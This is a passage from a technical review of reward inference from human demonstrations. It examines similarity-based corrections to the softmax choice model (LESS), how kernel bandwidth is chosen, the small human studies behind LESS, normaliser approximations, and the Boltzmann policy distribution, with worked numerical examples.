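The sum runs over distinct feature vectors x, not over trajectories, so n trajectories with identical features split the weight that one of them would get alone. If the walker's three right-hand paths have identical features and all four paths are equally good, the left path has probability 1/2 and each right-hand path has probability 1/6.

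This version fails as soon as the paths differ at all. Move the three right-hand paths a millimetre apart and they have three different feature vectors, so they count as three attributes and the left path drops to 1/4. Bobu and colleagues therefore replace the count n(ξ) with a graded measure of similarity:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(Φ(ξ), Φ(ξ′))

The similarity s is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the features become more different. The sum is over all available trajectories, including ξ, so it is at least 1. It measures how crowded the feature space is around ξ. For a continuum of trajectories, an integral replaces the sum.

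Suppose that each pair of right-hand paths has similarity s and that none of them resembles the left path. Each right path then has density 1 + 2s and the left path has density 1. With equal rewards, the probability of going left is

1 / (1 + 3/(1 + 2s)) = (1 + 2s)/(4 + 2s)

| Similarity on the right | Density of each right path | Left | Each right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
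| 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

LESS can thus treat the right side as one option, as three, or as anything in between. It also limits the effect of adding more paths. With n right-hand paths of pairwise similarity s, the probability of going left approaches s/(1 + s) as n grows. For s = 0.5 that limit is 1/3, whereas under a softmax it is 0.

### What the graded version gives up

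Once similarity is graded, LESS is no longer an attribute rule. It reduces the weight of trajectories that have similar neighbours. One could instead keep every feature vector as an attribute with its full value and grade only the intensities, so that a right-hand path also has some of its neighbours' attributes. The left path's probability would then stay at 1/4 for any similarity below 1, because three of the four attributes would still belong to the right side.

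As a result, it loses the guarantee that a new option never makes another one more popular. Start with one left path and one right path of equal reward, so that each has probability 1/2. Then add a right-hand path that is worse by 3 units of reward and has similarity 0.5 to the existing one. The density of both right paths is now 1.5, and the probability of going left is

1 / (1 + (1 + e⁻³)/1.5) = 0.59

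Hardly anyone takes the new path, but it reduces its neighbour's weight and so raises the left path's share. The choice-aversion model of road traffic has the same side effect. This can't happen with exact duplicates, because trajectories with the same features have the same reward.

An attribute rule can represent partial similarity without this side effect. For example, the right-hand paths could share one attribute, "on the right", and have one private attribute each, all with value 1/2, while the left path has a single attribute with value 1. The left path then has probability 1/2 against one right path and 1/3 against three. Adding an inferior path could not raise the left path's share. But the modeller would have to specify which attributes the trajectories share, and there is no obvious list of these for a continuum of trajectories.

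*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) studies the general problem of dividing weight among near-duplicates and proves that two natural requirements conflict. The first is that symmetrically placed items get equal weight and that a cluster of near-copies keeps the same total weight however many copies it contains. The second is that items very close together get nearly the same weight.

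The conflict appears with one isolated item and a tight cluster of three. The cluster gets a total weight of 1/2. If two of its items are much closer to each other than to the third, the first requirement gives 1/4 to the third and 1/8 to each of the other two. If the three form an equilateral triangle, each gets 1/6. As the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become almost indistinguishable, but their weights stay different.

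LESS with a fixed similarity function avoids this conflict. When the whole cluster is small, all three items are almost fully similar, and each gets about 1/6 in either arrangement. However, adding a copy can still change the weights of dissimilar items. Suppose two items have similarity 0.5 and a third resembles neither. The third item's weight is 0.429, and it rises to 0.435 if we add a copy of one of the other two, however far away the third item is. Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose as an axiom that adding a copy should leave the weights of distant items unchanged. LESS breaks that axiom, though only slightly in this case.

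### The kernel and its bandwidth

Bobu and colleagues measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve in the distance between two feature vectors:

s(Φ, Φ′) = exp(−‖Φ − Φ′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖Φ − Φ′‖ is the straight-line distance and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ, and 0.01 at 3σ. The formula omits the constant in front of a Gaussian density because it is the same for every pair and cancels from the probabilities.

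The bandwidth matters a great deal. Suppose that a single feature places the left path at 0 and the right-hand paths at 9, 10 and 11, with equal rewards everywhere. LESS then gives the following probabilities of going left:

| Bandwidth σ | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5.75 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.26 |

LESS corrects for the near-duplicates only if the bandwidth lies between the spacing within the right-hand group and the distance between the two sides. With a very small bandwidth, each path resembles only itself, and with a very large one, all four resemble each other. In both cases the densities are nearly equal, so LESS reduces to a softmax over the four paths. At σ = 1, the middle right-hand path gets less probability than each of its two neighbours (0.17 against 0.22) because it has close neighbours on both sides.

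To choose σ, Bobu and colleagues borrow a method from density estimation. A kernel density estimate puts a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. The best bandwidth is supposed to be the one that makes the observed points most probable under this sum. With m trajectories, the quantity to maximise has the form

Σ log [(1/m) Σ K(Φ(ξ), Φ(ξ′))]

where K is the Gaussian kernel with its constant, which grows as σ shrinks. The outer sum runs over ξ and the inner one over ξ′.

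Read literally, the printed criterion has no maximum. Its inner sum includes ξ′ = ξ, so with d features, a point's similarity to itself adds (2πσ²)^(−d/2)/m to its own density. That term goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, so the criterion can always be increased by narrowing the bandwidth. In the limit, LESS becomes the softmax it was meant to replace, except that exact duplicates still share their weight.

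*Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020) describes this well-known problem as a trivial maximum at zero. *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) gives the standard remedy of leaving each point out when computing the density at that point. As σ shrinks toward zero, a point with no exact twin then gets almost no density from the others, and the logarithm of that density goes to minus infinity, so the maximum lies at a positive bandwidth. The criterion in the LESS paper was probably meant to work this way.

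Leaving one trajectory out is not always enough, because many trajectories on a grid have exactly the same feature totals. If every trajectory shares its totals with at least one other, the remaining duplicate has the same effect as the omitted trajectory, and the criterion again grows without limit. *A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) describes the same problem in astronomical data with repeated measurements and solves it by leaving out all the repeats as well. A modeller could do the same with trajectories that share a feature vector.

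Even a corrected criterion may give an unsuitable bandwidth. For the four paths in the table, the leave-one-out maximum is at about σ = 5.75, because the left path has no near neighbour and only a wide bell curve gives it a reasonable density. This bandwidth gives a probability of 0.39 for going left, whereas a bandwidth of 3 would give 0.48. Four points are far too few for density estimation, but isolated points cause problems in larger samples too. *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* notes that researchers consider likelihood unsuitable for choosing bandwidths when the data have heavy tails.

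The criterion also selects the bandwidth that best describes how the trajectories are distributed, not the one at which people stop distinguishing between them, which is what LESS requires. The best bandwidth for density estimation usually shrinks as the sample grows, so a modeller who samples more trajectories will treat the same two paths as less similar, although nothing about the walker has changed.

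### The online study

Bobu and colleagues tested the basic prediction on people. They recruited 80 participants online, excluded three, and asked the rest to choose a path to a goal on a small grid. Forty of them were in a control trial, with one path on each side, to measure any existing preference for one side. Nineteen of the 40 (47.5%) went left. The other 37 participants had one path on the left and three similar paths on the right.

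The control trial, where the odds of going left are 19:21 (47.5%), determines both models' predictions. With three right paths, the softmax predicts odds of 19:63, or 23% going left. For LESS, the researchers set the density of the left path to 1 and of each right path to 3. The three right paths then count as one, so the prediction stays at 47.5%.

In the test trial, 15 of the 37 people (41%) went left, which is much closer to the LESS prediction than to the softmax prediction. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far observed counts are from predicted ones, is 6.27 for the softmax (p = 0.012) and 0.72 for LESS (p = 0.40). The data are evidence against the softmax and are compatible with LESS.

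With only 37 people, a result compatible with the prediction is weak evidence for it. An equivalence test is stricter because it succeeds only if the data show that the true share lies within a stated margin of the prediction. With 15 leftward choices out of 37, that margin has to be about 20 percentage points in each direction for the test to succeed at the 5% level. The study can therefore show only that the true share lies between about 27% and 68%. The softmax prediction of 23% is just outside that range.

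The people who went right did not spread out evenly over the three paths there. LESS predicts 17.5% for each of those paths, and a chi-square test over all four paths gives p = 0.12. (The paper reports one degree of freedom for this test, but the p-value fits three, which is correct for four paths.) Most of the discrepancy comes from the right side, where the size of the statistic implies that about half of the people took the same path. The discrepancy isn't significant, and it doesn't favour either model, because the softmax also predicts an even split. Both predictions assume that people found the three paths equally good, and the uneven split may mean that they didn't.

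### How much can 77 choices show?

The chi-square tests treat the control trial as an exact measure of people's preference. But 19 out of 40 is an estimate, and the true share could easily be 40% or 60%. A comparison that allows for chance in both trials uses the ratio of the odds in the test trial (15:22) to those in the control trial (19:21). The softmax predicts a ratio of 1/3, LESS predicts 1, and the observed ratio is 0.75. The difference from the softmax prediction then has a p-value of about 0.08.

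People chose the three right-hand paths as if together they were 1.3 options, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.3. If the control share were exact, the data would be about 11 times as probable under LESS as under the softmax. When the preference is fitted separately for each model, the data are about 4 times as probable under LESS. The study supports LESS, but the evidence is weaker than the published tests suggest.

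It also doesn't test the distinctive parts of LESS. The researchers set the densities by hand, so neither the Gaussian kernel nor the bandwidth affected the prediction. A pairwise similarity of 0.63 would reproduce the observed 41% exactly, but so would many other explanations. Any model in which people first choose a side also predicts 47.5%, as does an attribute rule with one attribute for each side. The result is evidence that people group similar paths, but it doesn't show that they group them by distance in a feature space.

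A different design could distinguish these models. With nine right-hand paths instead of three and no initial preference for either side, a softmax predicts that 10% of people go left, while a model in which people choose a side first predicts 50%. LESS predicts 36% if the paths have a pairwise similarity of 0.5. Moving the right-hand paths further apart should lower the leftward share under LESS but not under the side-first model. The study used one layout and one level of similarity, so it could not test either effect. People looking at a few paths on a small grid may also group them more readily than people moving through a real room, who don't see a list of alternatives.

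### Who decides what counts as similar?

The modeller has to supply the features that LESS uses, whereas Gul and colleagues derive attributes from people's choices. If people do not care about a feature, a learned reward can give it zero weight, but the feature still affects every similarity that LESS computes.

The features that determine how good a path is may not be the ones people use to group paths. In the example of the walker at the table, suppose that the only features are the path's length and its distance from the table. If the left path mirrors the right-hand ones closely enough, all four have almost the same features. Each then has a density of about 4, and LESS predicts 1/4 for the left path, just as the softmax does. To get 1/2, the modeller must add a feature for the side of the table, even if the walker has no preference between the sides.

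Too many features cause the opposite problem. If two right-hand paths differ by half a bandwidth in each feature, their similarity is 0.88 with one feature and 0.08 with twenty. If every pair of right-hand paths is this similar, the probability of going left falls from 0.48 with one feature to 0.28 with twenty. A long list of irrelevant features can therefore undo the correction unless the bandwidth is widened.

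The similarity between two trajectories also depends on the units of their features. If two paths differ only by ten centimetres of clearance, the distance between them is 0.1 when clearance is measured in metres and 10 when it is measured in centimetres. With a bandwidth of 1, their similarity is 0.995 in metres and practically zero in centimetres. Refitting the bandwidth solves this when there is only one feature, but with several features a single bandwidth cannot make up for a change in their relative scale. A softmax with a linear reward does not have this problem, because rescaling a feature only rescales its weight.

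These difficulties arise because LESS replaces one base measure with another. When there are very many trajectories and the bandwidth is small, dividing by density makes the total weight of a region depend on its volume in feature space instead of the number of trajectories in it. This is an improvement if the features reflect how people see their options, but the predictions still depend on which features are used. For the person crossing a ten-metre room, LESS gives the same two conflicting predictions as a softmax, one when the feature is speed and the other when it is duration.

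Anyone using a standard measure of similarity still has to choose which one. *Comparative analysis of trajectory similarity measures* (Tao et al., 2021) compared several on the movements of buses and of oystercatchers, a kind of wading bird, and found that both how similar two trajectories appear and how pairs rank by similarity can depend on the measure. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) makes the related point that models of human behaviour can score differently depending on how the evaluator represents trajectories, whether by hand-picked features or by a representation learned from data.

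The alternative is to ask people which trajectories are similar. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed participants three movements of a simulated robot arm at a time and asked which two were most alike. They then trained a neural network to place similar movements close together. Ten people answered 100 questions each, and the resulting representation was about twice as good as an untrained network's at predicting the relevant features (the arm's distances from a table and a laptop). It also helped predict the preferences of a person whose similarity judgements it had not been trained on.

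However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged the same movements differently from different viewpoints, and some struggled when two features conflicted. The researchers had told participants which two features mattered, so the study shows little about which features people would use unprompted. The study used the representation to learn rewards from pairwise comparisons, where crowding does not affect the normaliser. No one has yet tested whether LESS would predict people's choices better with similarities judged by people.

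## Does discounting similar trajectories improve reward inference?

LESS predicted people's choices somewhat better than the softmax in the online study. Bobu and colleagues also tested whether a robot using LESS infers the right rewards, both in simulation, where they knew the true reward, and with people who demonstrated tasks on a robot arm, where they did not.

### Simulated demonstrators

In the simulation, either the softmax or LESS generated the demonstrations, and the robot used one of the two models to infer the reward. Bobu and colleagues used 8 true rewards and 150 random seeds, so each generator produced 1,200 sets of demonstrations. The robot inferred the reward better when it used the same model that had generated the demonstrations.

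A walker with one left path and three identical right paths shows why. The preferred side has a reward of 1, the other side has a reward of 0, and β = 1. A walker who chooses between the two sides behaves as LESS predicts for identical paths, while one who chooses among the four paths follows the softmax. The table gives the average change per walk in the log odds of the true hypothesis.

| Walker | Observer | Truth: prefers left | Truth: prefers right |
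|---|---|---|---|
| Counts sides | Counts sides | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Counts sides | Counts paths | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| Counts paths | Counts paths | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Counts paths | Counts sides | −0.05 | 0.78 |

At 0.46 per walk, ten walks typically move the odds from even to about 100 to 1 in favour of the truth. A negative average means further walks push the observer towards the false hypothesis, though slowly here. When the models match, the average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative.

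The wrong model shifts the odds towards one of the two possible true rewards, which helps when that reward is the true one and hurts by the same amount when it isn't. Averaged over both cases, the wrong model therefore yields as much evidence as the right one. A test with only a few true rewards could make the wrong model look good if those rewards happened to be ones it overrates.

Some advantage for the matching model was predictable because, if the prior is also right, no other model can give the truth a higher log probability on average. The simulation therefore can't show that LESS is the better choice for real people. Using LESS to infer the rewards of people who count paths leads to much the same kind of error as using the softmax for people who group them. The case for LESS depends on which model describes people, and the main direct evidence on that is the 77 choices in the online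 study.

### Two hidden features

Bobu and colleagues also ran a test in which the robot's model lacked two of the features, and they interpret the results cautiously. Real robots' models usually lack some features too, because nobody can list everything a person notices about a movement.

A missing feature affects only the reward in a softmax model, but in LESS it also affects the similarities, because leaving out a feature can only bring two trajectories closer together. Suppose there are one left path and two right paths, and the right paths differ from each other by one bandwidth in each of four features. Their similarity is 0.14, and with equal rewards LESS gives the left path a probability of 0.36. If the robot cannot see two of those features and keeps the same bandwidth, it partly merges two options that the person may regard as distinct. Their similarity rises to 0.37, and the left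 path's probability rises to 0.41.

Hiding the features that separate left from right would instead remove the correction. The effect depends on which features are missing, so a test that hides one pair provides little evidence about the effect of hiding others.

### Replacing the normaliser with a sample

A program can compute the normaliser exactly on a small grid, but not for a robot arm, whose possible movements form a continuum. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) applies the maximum-entropy model to robot manipulation. It calls the normaliser the main computational challenge and estimates it from samples. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) distinguish three shortcuts: ignoring the normaliser, estimating it from samples, or replacing it with its largest term.

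In one example, a robot has to learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. A person demonstrates one angle s, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants the cup horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontally, then with equal priors and β = 1, the exact normalisers give "horizontal" a probability of 0.95. Without normalisers, the probability is 0.03, because every angle has a lower reward under "horizontal" than under "vertical". Approximating each normaliser by its largest term gives 0.83.

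Ignoring the normaliser is safe only if it is the same under every hypothesis. Hoegerman and Losey state that, for linear rewards with weights of unit length, this happens exactly when the possible feature totals form a sphere centred on zero. That condition is not enough, because the trajectories must also be spread evenly over the sphere, and near-duplicates can make them uneven. If the left path has a feature value of +1 and each of the three right paths has −1, the two values form such a sphere in one dimension, but at β = 1 the normaliser is 3.8 for a weight of +1 and 8.5 for a weight of −1.

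Approximating the normaliser by its largest term makes the number of paths irrelevant. In the original example, the highest reward at the table is 1 under both hypotheses, so the observer gets 0.73 after either walk, the same as if it counted sides instead of paths. Hoegerman and Losey justify this shortcut by proving that its error approaches zero as β grows if one trajectory is uniquely best. That condition fails here because the three right-hand paths tie. As β grows, the ratio between the exact normalisers approaches 3, while the shortcut keeps it at 1.

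The sampling method draws m trajectories and averages their exponentiated rewards:

Ẑ(w) = (1/m) Σ exp(β R(ξᵢ; w))

If the draws are uniform over all trajectories, this average converges to the normaliser times a constant, which cancels in Bayes' rule. In the cup example, the error in the robot's belief falls to zero as the sample grows. But with a small sample, the result depends on how many sampled trajectories happen to fall in each region.

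Suppose that the paths round the table form a continuum, with a quarter of them on the left. A sample of ten contains 2.5 left-hand paths on average, but samples with one or four are common. If someone walks on the right five times, the softmax observer's probability for "prefers right" is 0.75 when the sample contains one left-hand path and 0.98 when it contains four, even though the demonstrations are identical. With a sample of 1,000, equally common variation in the number of left-hand paths moves the probability only between about 0.925 and 0.942.

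If LESS treats all paths on the same side as identical, the number of paths on each side cancels out and the probability is 0.99 with either sample of ten. LESS still fails when the sample contains no paths from one side, which happens about 6% of the time with ten draws. When the similarities are only partial, LESS must estimate each trajectory's density from the same few draws, so some of the noise returns.

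### Twelve people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate three tasks on a robot arm with seven joints. They then inferred the rewards using samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 alternative trajectories, with ten samples of each size. Since they did not know the true rewards, they measured how consistent the posteriors were from one sample to the next.

On a task involving a laptop, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the softmax when there were 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but there was no difference with 300 or 1,000. This fits the example at the table, where a large sample makes both observers stable. The results for the other two tasks were less clear.

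When Bobu and colleagues pooled all the demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the softmax. Pooling can reverse a comparison of consistency because every demonstration is interpreted against the same sample, so the sampling errors add up. Suppose, depending on the sample, each demonstration changes the log odds between two rewards by −0.1 to 0.1 under one model and by 0.4 to 0.6 under another. After one demonstration, the posteriors vary by about five percentage points under both models. After twelve, they range from 0.23 to 0.77 under the first and from 0.992 to 0.999 under the second. The second model looks far more consistent because it is more confident, even if it favours the wrong reward.

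For the same reason, greater consistency on the laptop task does not show that LESS found the right reward. In the example with 1,000 alternatives, the softmax observer always ends up near 0.93 and the LESS observer near 0.99, and we can't tell from the spread within each group which number is better. A robot that ignored the demonstrations would be perfectly consistent. To measure accuracy, researchers could give people an explicit reward to demonstrate, such as points for each centimetre of clearance, or ask them afterwards to judge the movements that each model's inferred reward produces.

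### Drawing the alternatives again

The arm study's procedure also works as a check on any system that samples its normaliser. The tester repeats the inference about ten times, drawing a new set of alternatives each time but keeping the demonstrations, the prior and β fixed, then compares the posteriors and the movements the robot would choose under each. If the chosen movement changes, the result depends partly on the sample.

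A larger sample reduces this noise. In the table example, the standard deviation of the share of left-hand paths is 14 percentage points with ten draws and 1.4 with a thousand. But more draws do not correct a bias in their source. If three quarters of the draws are right-hand paths, the softmax observer converges on the answer for that proportion, even if the walker only cares about sides.

A second round should therefore change how the program draws alternatives, for example from uniform joint angles to uniform hand positions. A third could replace the softmax with LESS. If the chosen movement stays the same in every round, near-duplicates probably matter little for that task. If it changes, the modeller needs evidence about how people see the options, which computing the normaliser more precisely won't provide.

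### Later work with robots

The LESS paper won the best paper award at the 2020 ACM/IEEE conference on human–robot interaction, according to its project page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020). No one has run a large replication of either the online study or the arm study. Several later papers on learning from demonstrations and corrections keep the ordinary softmax and address other parts of the problem.

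Hoegerman and Losey improve the computation with Double Metropolis–Hastings, which moves step by step through candidate rewards. For each new candidate, the program generates an artificial demonstration that someone with that reward might give. It then compares how well the current and new candidates explain the real demonstration and the artificial one. The normalisers cancel in this comparison, so the program need not compute them. In simulations and user studies, the method recovered rewards more accurately than the three shortcuts, from both demonstrations and corrections. But it converges on the posterior of the trajectory-level softmax, so at the table it would reproduce the 0.81 after a left walk and the 0.63 after a right walk, including any distortion in those figures.

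*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead changes the set of alternatives, using a softmax to compare a person's movement with deformed versions of it. This makes most of the alternatives near-duplicates of the demonstration. If someone passes the table on the right and every deformed path also stays on the right, all the paths get the same reward for their side, so the walk provides no evidence about which side the person prefers. The robot can still learn about features that differ between the paths, such as distance from the table.

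*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still describes finding a representative set of alternatives as a key challenge, and proposes a way to decide how much each trajectory should contribute to the normaliser. LESS also adjusts these contributions, but the 2025 method aims to represent the normaliser better with less computation.

Researchers also disagree about how long the list should be. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) argues that a robot is bound to get the person's options wrong and should err towards listing too few, whereas Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards too many. Neither rule solves the near-duplicate problem, because the distortion depends on the proportion of each kind of path in the list. A list with 10 left-hand and 30 right-hand paths gives the same posterior as a list with one left-hand and three right-hand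 paths.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) also use the plain Boltzmann model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which studies people who are still discovering what they like. In one of their methods, the observer chooses the reward whose Boltzmann policy reproduces how often the person has taken each action so far. They prove that the average error shrinks to zero if the person's behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy for the true reward. An indifferent walker who chooses a side first never approaches such a policy, so this observer also wrongly infers a preference for the left.

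### Similarity weights for comparisons

Similarity weighting is more developed in learning from pairwise comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, three answers at corners of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added, the first two get 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and its copy together get 0.42.

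Within the pair, however, the original gets 0.025 and the copy 0.395. This hardly affects a reward learned from comparisons, because the two answers win about equally often and mainly their combined weight matters. But the numbers would be implausible as predicted choice probabilities, since people have no reason to take one of two nearly identical paths 16 times as often as the other. LESS would give the two almost equal weights.

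Procaccia and colleagues tested their weighted method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared differently about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the standard method's highest-rated topic changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's ratings stayed about the same. They built the example to show the problem, and they say it does not show how common near-copies are in practice. Because the annotators were simulated, the test also can't show whether the weights match human judgements of similarity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the guarantee still depends on how the modeller represents the answers, measures distance and defines the space of possible answers.

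A newer method, from *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026), requires only the distances between items. It connects every pair of items closer than a threshold, then groups items that have exactly the same connections. The simplest version divides the weight equally among groups, then equally among each group's members. The final weights are an average over many thresholds.

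Suppose the left path is at 0 and the right-hand paths are at 9, 10 and 11. Below a threshold of 2, all four paths have different connections, so the left path gets a weight of 1/4. Above it, the three right-hand paths form one group and the left path gets 1/2. Averaging evenly over thresholds from 0 to 8 gives the left path 0.44. Berriaud and colleagues prove that the total weight a cluster can gain from near-copies has a limit that doesn't depend on how many there are. Their main application is social media feeds, but the weights could also serve as a base measure for trajectories. The modeller would have to choose the largest threshold, just as LESS requires a bandwidth.

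*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) estimates similarity from people's choices instead of using a predefined distance. It replaces the softmax with a model in which the values people attach to different options follow a joint normal distribution. Near-duplicates then have highly correlated values, as overlapping routes do. The researchers prove that these correlations can be identified from choices of the best of three options, but not from pairwise comparisons.

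If one left path and two right paths are equally good on average and equally variable in value, people choosing between any two of them take each half the time, whether or not the right paths are near-duplicates. When people choose among all three, they take the left path a third of the time if the values are independent, 43% of the time if the two right paths' values have a correlation of 0.8, and half the time if those two values always coincide. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also report that a model allowing correlated values captured individual preferences better on several real datasets.

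A robot could collect such data by showing people three movements and asking which is best, but the amount of data needed is an obstacle. For n options, the estimator combines results from roughly n² groups of three, so 1,000 trajectories would require about a million groups, with many answers for each. Applying the method to a continuum of movements would require predicting the correlations from features, which the modeller would again have to choose.

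## What changes when people are modelled as choosing policies?

LESS and the route-choice models change how probability is divided among trajectories, but they still treat every trip as an independent draw. Under these models, someone who has passed the table on the left every day for a month is no more likely than a stranger to pass it on the left tomorrow. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead assumes that people choose a policy, not a trajectory. A policy sets the probabilities of the actions in every state, so a person shows the same tendencies whenever they return to the same place.

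### Mistakes that repeat

The trajectory-level softmax treats every departure from the best behaviour as noise. If the observer knows the reward, the model's prediction for the next action depends only on the current state:

P(a | s, all earlier states and actions) = π(a | s)

Here π is the softmax over actions given by the soft Bellman equation. In reward inference, past actions still matter because they change the observer's beliefs about the reward. When the reward is already known, as with the score in a game, past actions can't change those beliefs.

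People often repeat the same mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan call this systematic suboptimality, and suggest causes such as muscle memory, consistent biases and limited time to think. Their example is a commuter with three routes to work of different lengths, worth 4, 5 and 1. The commuter takes route A, the second-best, four days in a row. With β = 1, the softmax gives route B, the best one, a probability of e⁵/(e⁴ + e⁵ + e), or 72%, every day, including the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan report that their model gives route A a 73% probability on the fifth day.

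### A distribution over policies

The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) has the same form as the trajectory-level softmax, but the options are policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, meaning the total discounted reward it earns on average. The formula gives a density relative to a base measure over policies. An observer uses this distribution as a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. A policy gains weight in proportion to the probability it gave to the actions that the person took:

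P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

To predict the next action, the observer averages π(a | s) over all policies, using these updated weights.

For the commuter, a policy is three probabilities, p_A, p_B and p_C, that add up to one. Its expected return for one day is 4p_A + 5p_B + p_C. If the base measure is uniform over all such triples and β = 1, the calculation reproduces the published 73%. The table also shows the same method's predictions with the rewards left out.

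| Probability of route A | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level softmax | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| BPD | 35% | 52% | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| Same method without rewards | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 71% |

The last two rows are nearly the same. In this example, the prediction changes mainly because the model assumes that people are consistent, and very little because of the reward. The reward would contribute more with a larger β, but the model would then adapt more slowly. At β = 10, the probability of route A is 10% on the first day and 48% on the fifth.

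The published figure also counts only one day's reward, although J is defined as the sum of rewards over time. If the commute repeats every day and γ is 0.9, the total is ten times the daily average, which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10. How quickly the BPD learns a habit therefore depends on how much future reward the modeller includes.

An action in one state can also change the prediction for another state. Suppose a walker at the table can go left, which leads straight to the goal, or right, which leads to a corner. At the corner, they can carry on to the goal or turn back to the start. If we include only the four policies that always take the same action in each place, three reach the goal and earn a reward of 1. The fourth goes right and then turns back forever, earning nothing. With β = 3 and equal base weights, the model initially gives a probability of 0.66 that the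 walker would carry on at the corner. After the walker goes right, this rises to 0.95, because a walker who goes right can reach the goal only by carrying on.

### What the base measure assumes

A base measure over policies has to specify how random people are before reward is taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use an independent Dirichlet distribution over the action probabilities in each state. Its density is proportional to the product of those probabilities, each raised to the power α − 1, where α is the concentration. When α = 1, all lists of action probabilities are equally likely. When α is below 1, most of the weight goes to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. When α is large, most of it goes to policies that choose almost evenly among the actions.

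Without rewards, the effect of α has a simple formula. If a person has visited a state N times and taken a certain action n times, the predicted probability of that action on the next visit is

(n + α) / (N + Kα)

where K is the number of available actions. With six actions, seeing one of them once raises its probability from 17% to 55% if α = 0.2, but only to 29% if α = 1.

For the commuter, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 has a similar effect. At β = 1, the BPD then gives route A a probability of 31% on the first day, 76% on the second and 92% on the fifth. As α approaches zero, the first day's probabilities approach those of the softmax, and the probability that the commuter repeats that day's choice on every later day approaches 1. As α grows without limit, the probability of each route approaches 1/3, whatever the commuter chose before. Laidlaw and Dragan chose α = 0.2 for their main experiments,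 partly because past actions carry more information about future ones when α is low.

### Approximating the distribution

On a small problem like the commute, a program can integrate over all policies. In a game with many states, a policy must specify action probabilities for every state, and the space of policies is far too large to integrate over. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the BPD with a neural network that takes the current state and a latent vector z and returns action probabilities. Each value of z gives one policy, so drawing z from a normal distribution produces a distribution over policies, written q(π).

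Training makes q as close as possible to the BPD, in the sense of a low Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to maximising

E[β J(π)] + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the distribution over policies. The network has to produce policies that earn a high return but differ from one another. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the return. The entropy is harder, since nobody can compute it directly for a distribution over so many dimensions.

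The solution uses the fact that the entropy equals a constant minus the divergence of q from the base measure. A second network, the discriminator, estimates this divergence. It sees behaviour from policies that the first network produced and from policies drawn from the base measure, and learns to give high scores to the former and low scores to the latter. If the discriminator is perfect, its score for a policy is log(q(π)/p_base(π)), and the average score over the first network's policies is the divergence. The final objective is therefore

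E[β J(π) − d(π)]

where d(π) is the discriminator's score. The first network earns more by producing policies that look like draws from the base measure, as long as they also earn a good return.

In practice, the discriminator receives only ten state-action pairs at a time, because training became unstable with more. Ten pairs contain less information than a whole policy, so the scores probably underestimate the divergence. The resulting policies may therefore be less varied than the true BPD.

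Prediction also requires an approximation, because the observer has to work out which values of z fit the person's actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. The first, variational inference, describes the plausible values of each component of z with an independent bell curve and adjusts the curves after every action. It is slow and cannot represent two separate possibilities, such as a person who either always goes left or always goes right. The second draws 50,000 policies from the network, records how each one behaves, and trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action from everything that came before, without estimating z. The transformer learns from these examples how much a past action reveals about a future one.

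### Simulated apple pickers

In the first experiment, a simulated person walks back and forth round an obstacle in a gridworld, picking apples from a tree and dropping them in a basket. Each simulated person has a usual direction round the obstacle for each leg of the trip. A "consistency" value sets how often they take the usual direction, from 0.5, where they pick a direction at random each time, to 1, where they always take the usual one.

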